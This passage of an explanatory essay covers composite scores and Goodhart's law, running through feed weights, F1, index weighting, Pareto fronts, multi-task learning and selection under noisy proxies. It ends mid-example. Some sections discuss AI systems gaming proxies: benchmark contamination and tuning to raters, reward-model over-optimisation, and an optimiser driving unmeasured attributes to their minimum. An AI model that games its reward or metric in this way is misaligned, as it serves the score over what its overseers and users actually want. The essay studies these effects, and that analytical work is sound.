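# How Optimising a Single Composite Score Distorts Ranking and Classification Systems

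## Composite scores, proxies and Goodhart's law

A composite score is a single number that a system computes from several measurements and uses to rank or classify things. Social media feeds, search engines, credit checks, university league tables and AI model leaderboards all rely on such scores. The practice is old and often works well, but people who push hard to raise a score can do so without getting more of what they wanted. This is the best-known hazard of composite scores, and it is called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

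In this invented example, a feed has to decide which of two posts a user sees first. A model predicts the user's *engagement* with each post, meaning how likely the user is to like, reply to or share it. The feed multiplies each probability by that action's weight and adds up the results. A like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 3, while the weight of a reply changes from 2 to 5.

| | Like | Reply | Share | Score if a reply counts 2 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
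|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Post A ranks first when a reply has a value of 2, and post B ranks first when it has a value of 5, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips at a reply value of about 4.3, and better predictions cannot determine which side of 4.3 is right. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), a study of the ranking code that X (formerly Twitter) has made public, also distinguishes predicting reactions, which is forecasting, from deciding what each reaction is worth, which is a judgement by the platform. X revised that judgement in 2026, when it cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.

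The predicted like, reply and share are the *components* of the score, and the numbers that multiply them are its *weights*. *Ranking* means putting items in order. *Classification* means sorting them into classes, often just two, such as spam and not spam. The two tasks overlap because many classifiers start by giving every object a score. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) describes two ways to turn those scores into classes. A hospital that has its full list of patients can rank them and flag the top 5% for a cancer check. A hospital whose patients keep arriving needs a fixed threshold, such as an estimated probability of 0.9. Unlike the fixed threshold, the 5% rule makes each patient's result depend on who else is on the list.

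The *goal* is what the designer wants, and usually nobody can measure it directly. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it. For example, a platform that wants to know what people enjoy records what they click. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a 2017 medical study in which Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked for the items in patients' records that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were near the top, though none of these makes sense as a cause of stroke. The data recorded billing codes for stroke rather than strokes themselves. A patient acquires such a code only by seeing a doctor and getting the right tests, so the model was largely picking out people who use a lot of health care. The label differed from the goal from the start, without anyone gaming it. *A Job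 I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) shows the same difficulty in job recommendation, where neither the applications people make nor the hires that follow are enough, alone, to recover the ranking that would serve job seekers best.

### Forms of composite score

The weighted sum is the most common form of composite score, and an average over benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) is a weighted sum with equal weights. Strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. Suppose system A scores 1, 1 and 0 on three tests and system B scores 0.6 on each. A ranks higher, with an average of 0.67, despite scoring 0 on one test. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen under any weighted average with positive weights, whichever component is critical. It recommends checking the critical requirement separately and using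 the score to rank only the systems that pass.

Multiplying the components makes it harder for a high value on one to offset a low value on another, since a zero anywhere gives a zero overall. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* derives a score of this kind. The best ranking for a job seeker orders vacancies by the product of the chance that the person applies, the chance of being hired after applying, and the expected benefit of a successful application. The composite is justified here because a job is a poor recommendation if the applicant either cannot get it or does not want it.

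Classification has a well-known composite of its own, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of accepted items that truly belong to the class. *Recall* is the share of items in the class that the classifier accepts. Write TP for correct acceptances (true positives), FP for wrong acceptances (false positives) and FN for wrong rejections (false negatives). Then:

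- Precision: P = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall: R = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which stays near the smaller of the two. A classifier with precision 0.9 and recall 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.18. A more general version, Fβ = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R), has a parameter β for how much more the user cares about recall than about precision. So F1 also contains a weight, β = 1, which treats precision and recall as equally important, and people who report F1 rarely defend that choice.

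The F1 formula leaves out correct rejections. This suits information retrieval, the subject of the 1979 book in which C. J. van Rijsbergen developed the underlying measure, because someone judging a search engine does not care how many irrelevant documents it left out. It also suits rare conditions, where correct rejections can make a poor classifier look accurate. If 10 patients in 1,000 have cancer, a classifier that clears everybody is right 99% of the time but misses every case. Christen and colleagues consider F1 inappropriate when correct decisions about both classes matter, and they found many publications that give no reason for using it beyond custom. They also pass on one recollection that the name "F" came into use around a 1992 conference because someone mistook a different function in van Rijsbergen's book for this one.

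Machine learning also builds composites into training itself. To train a neural network is to adjust its parameters, θ, so as to lower a cost that typically has the form

J(θ) = error(θ) + λ × penalty(θ).

A common penalty grows with the size of the parameters and so discourages needlessly complex fits. The penalty's weight, λ, is like any other weight in that its value affects the result. If λ is too low, the model memorises its training data, and if it is too high, the model learns little. Thomas and Uminsky point out that in deep learning a measure is the target by definition, which is why they think Goodhart's law matters so much in the field.

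### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Goodhart's law began as a joke about British monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank of England, where he worked, asked him around 1970 to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. His estimates suggested that it had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his work as one argument for lifting its direct controls on credit in 1971, since interest rates alone could keep money growth in check if the relationship held. But in 1972 and 1973 broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than his equation predicted.

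Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the reform, though critics blamed lax policy. The reform encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates, which changed the behaviour that his equation described. The equation for narrow money held up. Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and he noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In what he calls a "jocular footnote", written for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he stated that a statistical regularity will collapse when a government relies on it for control.

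The most quoted version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was writing about a relationship between economic variables, whereas this wording covers any measure, including exam results and hospital waiting times. It is also too absolute. It is more defensible to say that a measure tends to become a worse guide to the goal once it is a target, by an amount that varies from case to case. The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea independently, and arguably earlier. In what is now called Campbell's law, he argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort the activity it monitors.

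### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. It uses G for the goal and M for the proxy, and describes a decision-maker who keeps only the cases where M is above some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the *selection pressure*, which is how strongly a system favours high scores. For example, keeping the top 1% is stronger selection than keeping the top half.

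Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Suppose a proxy M equals the goal G plus noise, as when a literary prize ranks 500 manuscripts by one judge's marks. The manuscript with the top mark is probably good, but the judge probably also marked it generously, so the organisers should expect a second judge to give it a lower mark. It is still the best choice given the marks they have. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact proxy.

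Extremal Goodhart occurs when high scores fall in a range where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Essay-grading software of the late 2010s based its scores mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, which plausibly accompany good writing in ordinary student essays. Thomas and Uminsky report that randomly generated gibberish with plenty of sophisticated words also scored well. A simple model that fits the middle of the range can fail in this way at the extremes, and so can a correct model if the world itself works differently there. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

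In causal Goodhart, the decision-maker acts to raise the score in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, if a company ranks versions of its AI model by their benchmark results and the benchmark's questions get into the training data, scores rise without a matching rise in ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) adds that selective reporting and tuning to raters' tastes have the same effect, and argues that the score then increasingly measures the optimisation process itself. The problem comes from acting to raise the score, not from choosing among finished models by their scores.

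Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. For example, an online shop ranks products by their reviews, and sellers buy fake ones. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the shop's score is M = G + X, where G is quality and X is anything else that moves the score. A seller who knows the rule raises X on the products it most wants to sell, and the shop then promotes those products because it selects on M.

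The categories overlap. For example, a student who submits gibberish to an essay grader exploits an extremal weakness for adversarial reasons. Goodhart's own case also looks like a mixture, since the Bank changed the rules and commercial banks then pursued their own profits, although Manheim and Garrabrant caution that their categories do not match what the original law was about. One forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that regressional Goodhart "isn't Goodhart". The objection has some force, because in the prize example marks relate to quality exactly as they did before anyone gave out a prize. With simple noise of this kind, picking the top scorer is still the right decision, and the only mistake is to expect too much of that scorer. Under the other three mechanisms, optimising the score harder can leave the designer worse off than optimising it gently.

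### Why designers want one number

The simplest reason to combine the components despite these hazards is that a feed has only one top slot. In the opening example, post A has more likes and shares and post B has more replies, so the feed can't rank them without a rule for weighing likes and shares against replies. Combining several objectives into one number, called *scalarisation*, provides that rule. Comparing classifiers requires a similar rule, because one may raise more false alarms while another misses more cases.

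Companies also need a way to judge A/B tests, in which they show the old and new versions of a product to different groups of users. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide for engineers at Google and elsewhere, says that launch decisions are easy only when no metric gets worse. Other launches involve a trade-off between metrics. If a team fixes the weights in its composite score before the test, it cannot decide afterwards based on whichever metric happened to go up.

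A single number also gives a team a shared target. Google advises machine learning developers to agree on one metric to optimise, because choosing a model is hard when different metrics favour different models. It also advises them to set separate acceptability goals that a model has to meet. This is much the same split as the one recommended in the financial-documents paper.

Combining measurements can also reduce error. If several components track the same goal and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, so the average of four equally noisy readings has half the typical error of one. Thomas and Uminsky accept the value of several measures but advise against combining them into a single score, partly because people find it harder to game many metrics at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria,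 including mentoring and quality of work. However, a bonus is a single sum of money, so somebody at the firm still has to decide how much each criterion counts, and a composite score can remain even if nobody writes it down.

### Three claims about harm

Critics attribute three main effects to optimising composite scores. First, tuning a classifier to a single score may tighten its *decision boundary*, the line or surface that separates the inputs it accepts from those it rejects, so that it rejects valid but unusual cases. Second, a ranking loses diversity as it fills with items that resemble whatever scores best. Third, *producers* (the authors, publishers or sellers whose content a system ranks) *game* the scores, raising them without improving what they are meant to measure.

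All three claims are empirical, and none of them follows from the arithmetic of a weighted sum. A metric that favours recall can widen a decision boundary. Results may look alike because the available items were already alike. Gaming is perhaps the hardest to establish, because a seller whose score has gone up may have made a better product, and telling the difference requires a measure of quality that the score does not already contain.

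## How a weighted sum settles conflicts between objectives

### From predictions to a sorted list

The invented feed had only two posts to compare, but a large platform chooses among millions of items and has to work in stages. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, describe the stages for a job site. A fast retrieval model cuts millions of vacancies down to the hundreds or thousands that look relevant to the user. Separate models then estimate how likely the user is to view, click on and apply for each of these. The site combines the estimates in a weighted sum and recommends the vacancy with the highest total, whereas a feed sorts all the candidates by their totals. The score of item j is

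s(j) = α₁f₁(j) + α₂f₂(j) + … + αₖfₖ(j),

where f₁ to fₖ are the predictions for the k behaviours, usually ten or fewer, and α₁ to αₖ are their weights. According to Hsu and colleagues, Meta, LinkedIn, Microsoft, X, Snapchat, Pinterest and Spotify have all stated or suggested that they use some version of this system.

Past records are enough to train the prediction models but not to set the weights, so platforms usually test different weights on live users. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes this process at two short-video platforms, each with over 160 million monthly users, where the ranking model predicts nine behaviours. The platforms had first searched for the weights whose scores best matched users' tendency to return, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of live tests.

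To improve on those weights, the researchers varied them at random for 4.5 million users over three weeks and learned which values did most for long-term growth. They then tried the learned weights on 6.4 million users for two weeks. The number of heavy users rose by 0.07% to 0.30%, with no detectable change in how many people came back the next day. In a trial with 10 million users on the second platform, next-day returns rose by 0.01% to 0.25%. With this method, people no longer set the weights themselves, but somebody still has to decide that the weights should serve growth.

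Hsu and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum can give a user the best available recommendation if the predictions are accurate on average at every level, the retrieval stage lets suitable items through, and the weights are proportional to how much the user cares about each outcome. The proof assumes that the user's benefit is itself a weighted sum of the outcomes, so it can't establish whether adding them is the right approach.

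### Weights as exchange rates

Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight doubles every score. Each ratio is an exchange rate, which *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) explains as the amount one component must rise to offset a one-unit fall in another. If a reply has a weight of 5 and a like has a weight of 1, a 0.10 rise in a post's predicted chance of a like offsets a 0.02 fall in its predicted chance of a reply.

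A weighted sum trades one component against another at the same rate at every level, so a component that is close to failure gets no extra protection. Suppose a company scores an AI assistant's answers from 0 to 1 on usefulness, with a weight of 0.7, and on privacy, with a weight of 0.3. An answer that leaks personal data scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.1 for privacy, which makes 0.66. A careful answer scores 0.5 and 0.9, which makes 0.62, so the answer that leaks data ranks first. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the careful answer ahead, but a large enough gain in usefulness would still offset the same loss of privacy. The gain needed rises from about 0.34 to about 0.53. To rule out the trade altogether, the company would need a privacy weight so large that no possible gain in usefulness could offset the loss, which would in effect make privacy a constraint.

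A weighted sum trades one component for another at a constant rate, which suits interchangeable components, such as revenue from two products, better than others. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries on health, education and income, was a weighted average until 2010, when its designers switched to a geometric mean (the cube root of the three components multiplied together). Under the new formula, a country that scores 0.9 on health and 0.3 on education gains three times as much from a small improvement in education as from an equal one in health.

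### Stated weight and actual influence

A component with a large weight may have little effect on the ranking if scores on it barely differ, although people tend to read a weight as a measure of importance. If every model on a leaderboard scores between 88 and 90 on one benchmark and between 30 and 80 on another, a lead of more than 2 points on the second benchmark always decides the order in an equal-weight average. The first benchmark therefore has almost no influence, despite having half the weight.

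Paruolo and colleagues describe a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. They measure a component's influence by its squared correlation with the final score. This is the share of the variation in scores that would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same value on that component.

| | Publications | Teaching | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
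| Influence if spreads are equal and nothing correlates | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Influence if publications have 7 times the variance | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Influence if spreads are equal but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

(The paper prints 0.016 instead of 0.11 in the unequal-variance case, but that must be a slip, since the influences of uncorrelated components add up to 1.)

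The dean can correct for unequal variances by standardising, which means dividing each component by its standard deviation. Many index builders instead rescale each component to run from 0 to 1, which leaves the variances unequal.

Standardising the components does not remove the correlation between them. When teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, professors who do well on one tend to do well on the other, and the score double-counts what the two have in common. Each then has nearly three times the influence of publications, although the formula gives all three equal weight. With a perfect correlation, the two would act as a single component with double the weight.

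In published rankings, a component's stated weight can also differ from its influence on the score. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four components weights from 11% to 33%, yet all four had roughly equal influence because they correlated so strongly. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index gave "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World" the same weight, but because some of the index's components correlated negatively, holding the first fixed would have removed about two thirds of the variation in countries' scores, and holding the second fixed only 9%.

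A designer can adjust the weights to get the intended influence. In *Purely analytic composites*, Beauducel and Kock (2026) multiply the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix (the table of correlations between every pair of components). Each component's correlation with the score is then proportional to its intended weight. For the dean's correlated case, this method leaves the weight on publications at 1 and cuts the other two to 0.59. They also tested the method on simulated data with five components, two of which had double weight and so should have had four times the influence of the others. The corrected weights achieved this throughout, whereas ordinary weights did so only when the correlations were all nearly equal.

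Beauducel and Kock find it hard to see why anyone who chose weights on principle would let the data alter them. But under their correction, an extra standard deviation of teaching adds only 59% as much to the professor's score as an extra one of publications, and the dean may have meant them to add the same amount. Stronger correlations can make the correction absurd. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give the components of five real indices their stated importance. In four of the indices, at least one weight had to be negative, so a country or university would lose points by improving on that component.

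The dean has to decide whether she wants equal weights or equal influences. The weights are useful to a professor planning next year's work, because they show how much each kind of improvement adds to the score, while the influences help explain why certain professors came top. The dean may even want the double counting, if teaching and administration are both imperfect signs of a commitment to students that she values highly.

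### Options that no weighting selects

A designer who understands all this may still find that no weights produce the result she wants. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that nothing dominates, so moving from one to another always means giving something up. A weighted sum of objectives, known as linear scalarisation, always selects an option on the front when all the weights are positive, because any option that dominated it would have a higher total. However, some options on the front never have the highest total, whatever the weights.

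Suppose a company has three recommendation models and measures the accuracy and diversity of each. Model A scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.20 for diversity, B scores 0.65 and 0.50, and C scores 0.40 and 0.90. All three are on the Pareto front. If w is the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on diversity, their totals are:

- A: 0.90w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.70w
- B: 0.65w + 0.50(1 − w) = 0.50 + 0.15w
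- C: 0.40w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 − 0.50w

| Weight on accuracy | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.650 | C |
| 0.58 | 0.606 | 0.587 | 0.610 | C |
| 0.59 | 0.613 | 0.589 | 0.605 | A |
| 0.70 | 0.690 | 0.605 | 0.550 | A |

B beats A only when w is below 0.545 and beats C only when w is above 0.615, so it never beats both. Between those two values B, the most balanced model, comes last. When w rises past 0.583, the choice switches from C to A, which raises accuracy from 0.40 to 0.90 and lowers diversity from 0.90 to 0.20. An engineer who raised the weight slowly to find a compromise would never get one. Yet a company might well prefer B, because it is the only model with at least 0.45 on both measures.

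B cannot win under any weighting because of where the three models lie on a graph with accuracy on the horizontal axis and diversity on the vertical axis. The midpoint of the straight line from A to C is (0.65, 0.55), directly above B. The weighted total at the midpoint is the average of A's and C's totals, so at least one of those two models does as well as the midpoint or better. The midpoint beats B whenever diversity has any weight, and if diversity has none, A wins on accuracy alone. If B's diversity rose to 0.56, just above the line, B could win, but only for weights between about 0.576 and 0.590.

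The same argument applies to any number of options and objectives. A weighted sum can select only the points where a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two objectives, touches the set of options from outside. If the front is convex, meaning that it bulges outwards everywhere, some set of weights selects each point on it. If the front has a dent, no weights select the options inside it, even when those options are sensible compromises.

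### Training one network on several tasks

Machine learning researchers have disputed for years whether these dents matter in practice. An engineer who trains one neural network on several tasks has a separate measure of error, or *loss*, for each task, and usually minimises a weighted sum of the losses. A change to the shared parameters that lowers one loss may raise another. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) objected to weighted sums because even experts find good weights hard to choose, and because no weights reach the dented parts of the front.

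Researchers have developed many specialised optimisers as alternatives to a weighted sum. PCGrad computes the parameter change that would help each task, then removes the conflicting parts before combining the changes. MGDA searches for a step that lowers all the losses at once. The papers that introduced these methods typically reported better results than a weighted sum.

In 2022 two groups tried to reproduce those gains and mostly could not. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared specialised optimisers with the simplest method, an unweighted sum, on reading overlapping handwritten digits, recognising 40 attributes of celebrities' faces, interpreting street scenes and controlling a simulated robot. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the unweighted sum, and some were far slower. PCGrad took about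 35 times as long as the sum on the face task. On a set of 50 robot tasks, three of the optimisers needed more than a week for a run that took about 15 hours with the sum.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by preventing overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely. Stopping training early or using standard penalties helped the plain sum as much. They offer this as only a partial explanation and accept that the plain sum may do worse in settings they did not test.

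The other group, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) at Google, varied the weights. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, they trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as changing a weight. Every specialised optimiser landed on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. The optimisers' extra calculations also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. When the researchers instead used that computing time to train a larger network with an ordinary weighted sum, translation improved in both languages.

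Xin and colleagues suspect that many earlier gains came from comparisons with badly tuned weighted sums. Published error rates for the same weighted-sum method on the face data range from 8.71% to 9.99%, and settings such as the learning rate mattered much more than the choice of optimiser. The two groups disagree about the weights. On the street scenes, Kurin and colleagues found an unweighted sum good enough even though one loss was about ten times the other, while most of Xin and colleagues' best models were trained with a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss.

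In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied with a proof about two-layer linear networks, a very simple kind in which all the tasks share the first layer. If that layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once, so the front shrinks to a single point that any weights will reach. If the layer is narrower, improving one task can worsen another, and weighted sums reach the whole front only if the tasks' best predictions correlate in a particular way. In a simple random model, the chance of this falls exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

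They also fitted 100,000 models with randomly chosen weights to three tasks, each predicting the torque in a robot arm. The results bunched at the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where a model does well on only one or two tasks. MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle that the weighted sums had not produced.

Hu and colleagues do not dispute the earlier experiments, and the two sets of results are more compatible than they first appear. For the narrowest shared layer, the proof requires that flipping the signs of some tasks' predictions can remove every negative correlation. Two tasks always meet this condition, because one flip is enough, and Xin and colleagues drew their trade-off curves for pairs of tasks. For the 40 face attributes, both 2022 papers reported average performance, which is itself a weighted sum and therefore a poor way to detect that balanced solutions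 are missing. Xin and colleagues also found that the ranking of the specialised optimisers depends on how the average is weighted. MGDA beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the result, but did worse when the languages counted equally.

The proof covers only linear networks whose tasks share the same inputs, and only when the shared layer has either one unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks. It may not carry over to large modern networks, which have far more spare capacity.

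Hu and colleagues also suggest choosing between models at random as a remedy, and this works for the recommendation models too. A company that used A for half its requests and C for the other half would average 0.65 for accuracy and 0.55 for diversity, which is better than B. If only the average matters, the company doesn't need B. But random choice doesn't help a user who wants each set of recommendations to be balanced, because every set comes from either A or C.

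Later work has mostly accepted both findings and turned to the computation needed to choose weights. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) notes that equal weights often match the specialised methods, many of which need a lot of memory, but that searching for better weights takes more computation with every added task. *AutoScale* (2025) agrees that weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front and still perform as well as the alternatives, or better, in large experiments. It treats finding good weights efficiently as the main open problem and proposes a way to do so within a single training run. A tuned weighted sum is therefore a reasonable starting point for most people who train a network on several tasks. The case for another method is strongest when there are many tasks, the shared capacity is small and a poor result on any one task would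 matter.

### When the right choice depends on context

A fixed set of weights also applies the same trade-offs to every user in every situation. On the job site that Hsu and colleagues describe, one group of users might prefer attractive vacancies, while another prefers vacancies that suit their background. The site usually gives everybody the same weights, partly because separate weights for demographic groups could be unlawful or unfair. Standard tuning then tends to fit the weights to the majority's preferences, so the minority gets worse recommendations even if every prediction is equally accurate for both groups.

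Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, give a formal result about a related problem with AI assistants. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a document. The assistant should write the summary if the document is the user's own, but should first check that it has permission if the document contains someone else's private data. Suppose also that a scoring rule receives only ratings for helpfulness and clarity, and that "summarise" and "ask first" each get the same ratings in both situations. Because its inputs are identical, the rule must put the two actions in the same order both times, whatever its weights, so it gets at least one situation wrong.

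The proposition is correct but narrow. Its proof does not depend on addition, so it applies equally to a product of the ratings or any other fixed formula that uses only those ratings. The rule fails because the ratings leave out relevant information. If the designer adds a component that records whether the document contains another person's data, the inputs for the two cases differ, and a weighted sum with a large enough penalty can choose correctly in both. Zhou and colleagues say that the result does not make scalarisation "impossible in principle". In their view, the hard part is working out which facts the score needs to include.

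The paper also suggests how to check whether a single score is good enough for a task. The score's ranking of possible actions should agree closely with human or institutional judgement, and the top-scoring action should rarely break an applicable constraint. Both should remain true, within set margins, under unusual or hostile conditions. By this test, a single score can be a sound choice for code that engineers can run against tests, or for mathematics with answers that a computer can check. The paper reports no experiments, so it remains unknown how often real assistants meet two situations with identical scores but opposite right answers.

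## What happens to the goal as selection on the score gets stronger

After choosing the weights, a designer still has to decide how much selection pressure to apply. In AI training, the pressure grows the longer a developer trains a model to raise its score. Stronger selection gives people more reason to game the score, but it can also hurt the goal even when nobody is gaming it. Whether it does depends on the errors in the score and on what the score leaves out.

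### When the errors are normal

In the literary-prize example, a manuscript's mark is M = G + X, where G is its quality and X is the judge's error. Suppose the two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. A manuscript with a mark of 4 then has an expected quality of only 2. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the mark. If their variances differ, quality's share of the mark is its share of the total variance:

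E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

The correlation between mark and quality is the square root of that share, which here is √0.5, or 0.71.

If four judges mark every manuscript and their errors are independent, the error in their average mark has a variance of 1/4. An average mark of 4 then implies an expected quality of 4 × 1/1.25 = 3.2, and the correlation with quality rises to 0.89. But judges often make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all overrate long books. If every pair of errors correlates at 0.5, the variance of the average error is (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625, and the correlation reaches only 0.78. Adding more such judges could not raise it above 0.82, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

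An average of 4 from four judges is rarer than a 4 from one judge, so a fairer comparison has the jury keep the same share of manuscripts as the single judge.

| | Correlation with quality | Expected quality at a mark of 4 | Average quality of the top half | Average quality of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 1.88 |
| Four judges, errors correlate at 0.5 | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 2.09 |
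| Four judges, independent errors | 0.89 | 3.2 | 0.71 | 2.38 |
| A perfect judge | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 2.67 |

A composite therefore beats a single measure when its components track the same goal and their errors are at least partly separate. The weights also have to allow for differences in reliability. If a good proxy has an error variance of 1 and a poor one has an error variance of 4, their plain average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than the good proxy alone. Weighting them 0.8 and 0.2 reduces it to 0.8.

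Stricter selection raises average quality in every row of the table, but it weakens the correlation between marks and quality among the manuscripts that remain. With one judge, the correlation falls from 0.71 across all manuscripts to 0.30 within the top 1% and 0.18 within the top one in a million. The remaining manuscripts have nearly equal marks but still vary a good deal in quality, so the marks are a poor guide to which one is best.

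El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that with normally distributed errors this correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern "benign" in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* because the expected value of the goal keeps growing as selection gets stronger. They show that the pattern also holds when the error depends on the goal, provided the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error.

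### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are rare under a power law, but far less rare than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add power-law errors to a goal that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the chance of an error above x is proportional to x^−2.5 and a system keeps only items that score above 3. An item with a goal value of 1 needs an error above 2 to pass, and an item with a goal value of 0 needs an error above 3, so the better item is about 2.8 times as likely to pass. If the threshold is 100, the two items need errors above 99 and 100. The better one is then less than 3% more likely to pass, so selection is almost random with respect to the goal.

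Among the items that pass the threshold, the bad ones can even score higher than the good ones. When a power-law error exceeds some high level, it overshoots by an amount that is, on average, proportional to that level. At the threshold of 3, good items that pass overshoot by about 1.3 on average and bad ones by 2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated what happens when the score's correlation with the goal is above 0.9999 across all items. As selection got stricter, the average goal value of the selected items rose, then fell sharply, and ended where it would have been with no selection.

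They draw a rule of thumb from this case. If ρ is the correlation between score and goal across all items, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

α = √(ρ⁻² − 1).

The right-hand side equals the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. In the power-law case, the correlation among the survivors turns negative when roughly that fraction is kept. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest fraction the rule allows is the top 48% (the paper gives 49%). With a correlation of 0.99, it is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

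Few real scores could meet that standard, but the rule is too strict for general use. For the single judge with normal errors it gives α = 1, which allows no selection at all, although the judge's top 1% is far better than the average manuscript. The rule is also too strict for some power-law errors. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the goal follows a power law too, it would set the limit at one item in 256, but the harm begins only at about one in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, as it might where a few items are worth far more than the rest, the correlation among the top items rises towards 1. The rule is best read as a warning about cases where the goal is bounded but the error is not.

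*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models, which are networks that score AI answers so that developers can train an AI system to produce higher-scoring ones. The paper proves that, if error and goal are independent, selecting on a score with light-tailed error can raise the goal without limit, while a sufficiently heavy-tailed error brings the goal back to its unselected average. One open reward model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were roughly normal, which suggests but does not prove that its errors are light-tailed.

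Kwa and colleagues note that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi have since given an example where it fails because the worst items tend to have the largest errors. In that example, strict selection drives the goal to its lowest possible value, so choosing at random would be better, and a lighter tail makes the goal fall even faster. A designer who knows only that a score correlates well with the goal therefore can't tell how strictly it is safe to select on that score, and has to check some of the top scorers by other means.

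### When the score leaves something out

Extra judges are no help with a quality that none of them marks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in a model without any random error. The designer's goal depends on several attributes, and the score includes only some of them. The model makes four main assumptions:

- The goal rises with every attribute, and the score rises with every attribute that it includes.
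- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit, raising one means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The optimiser goes on until the score is as high as it can be.

If such a process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the optimiser could reduce it further to raise the score.

The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with high diversity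 and well-being.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
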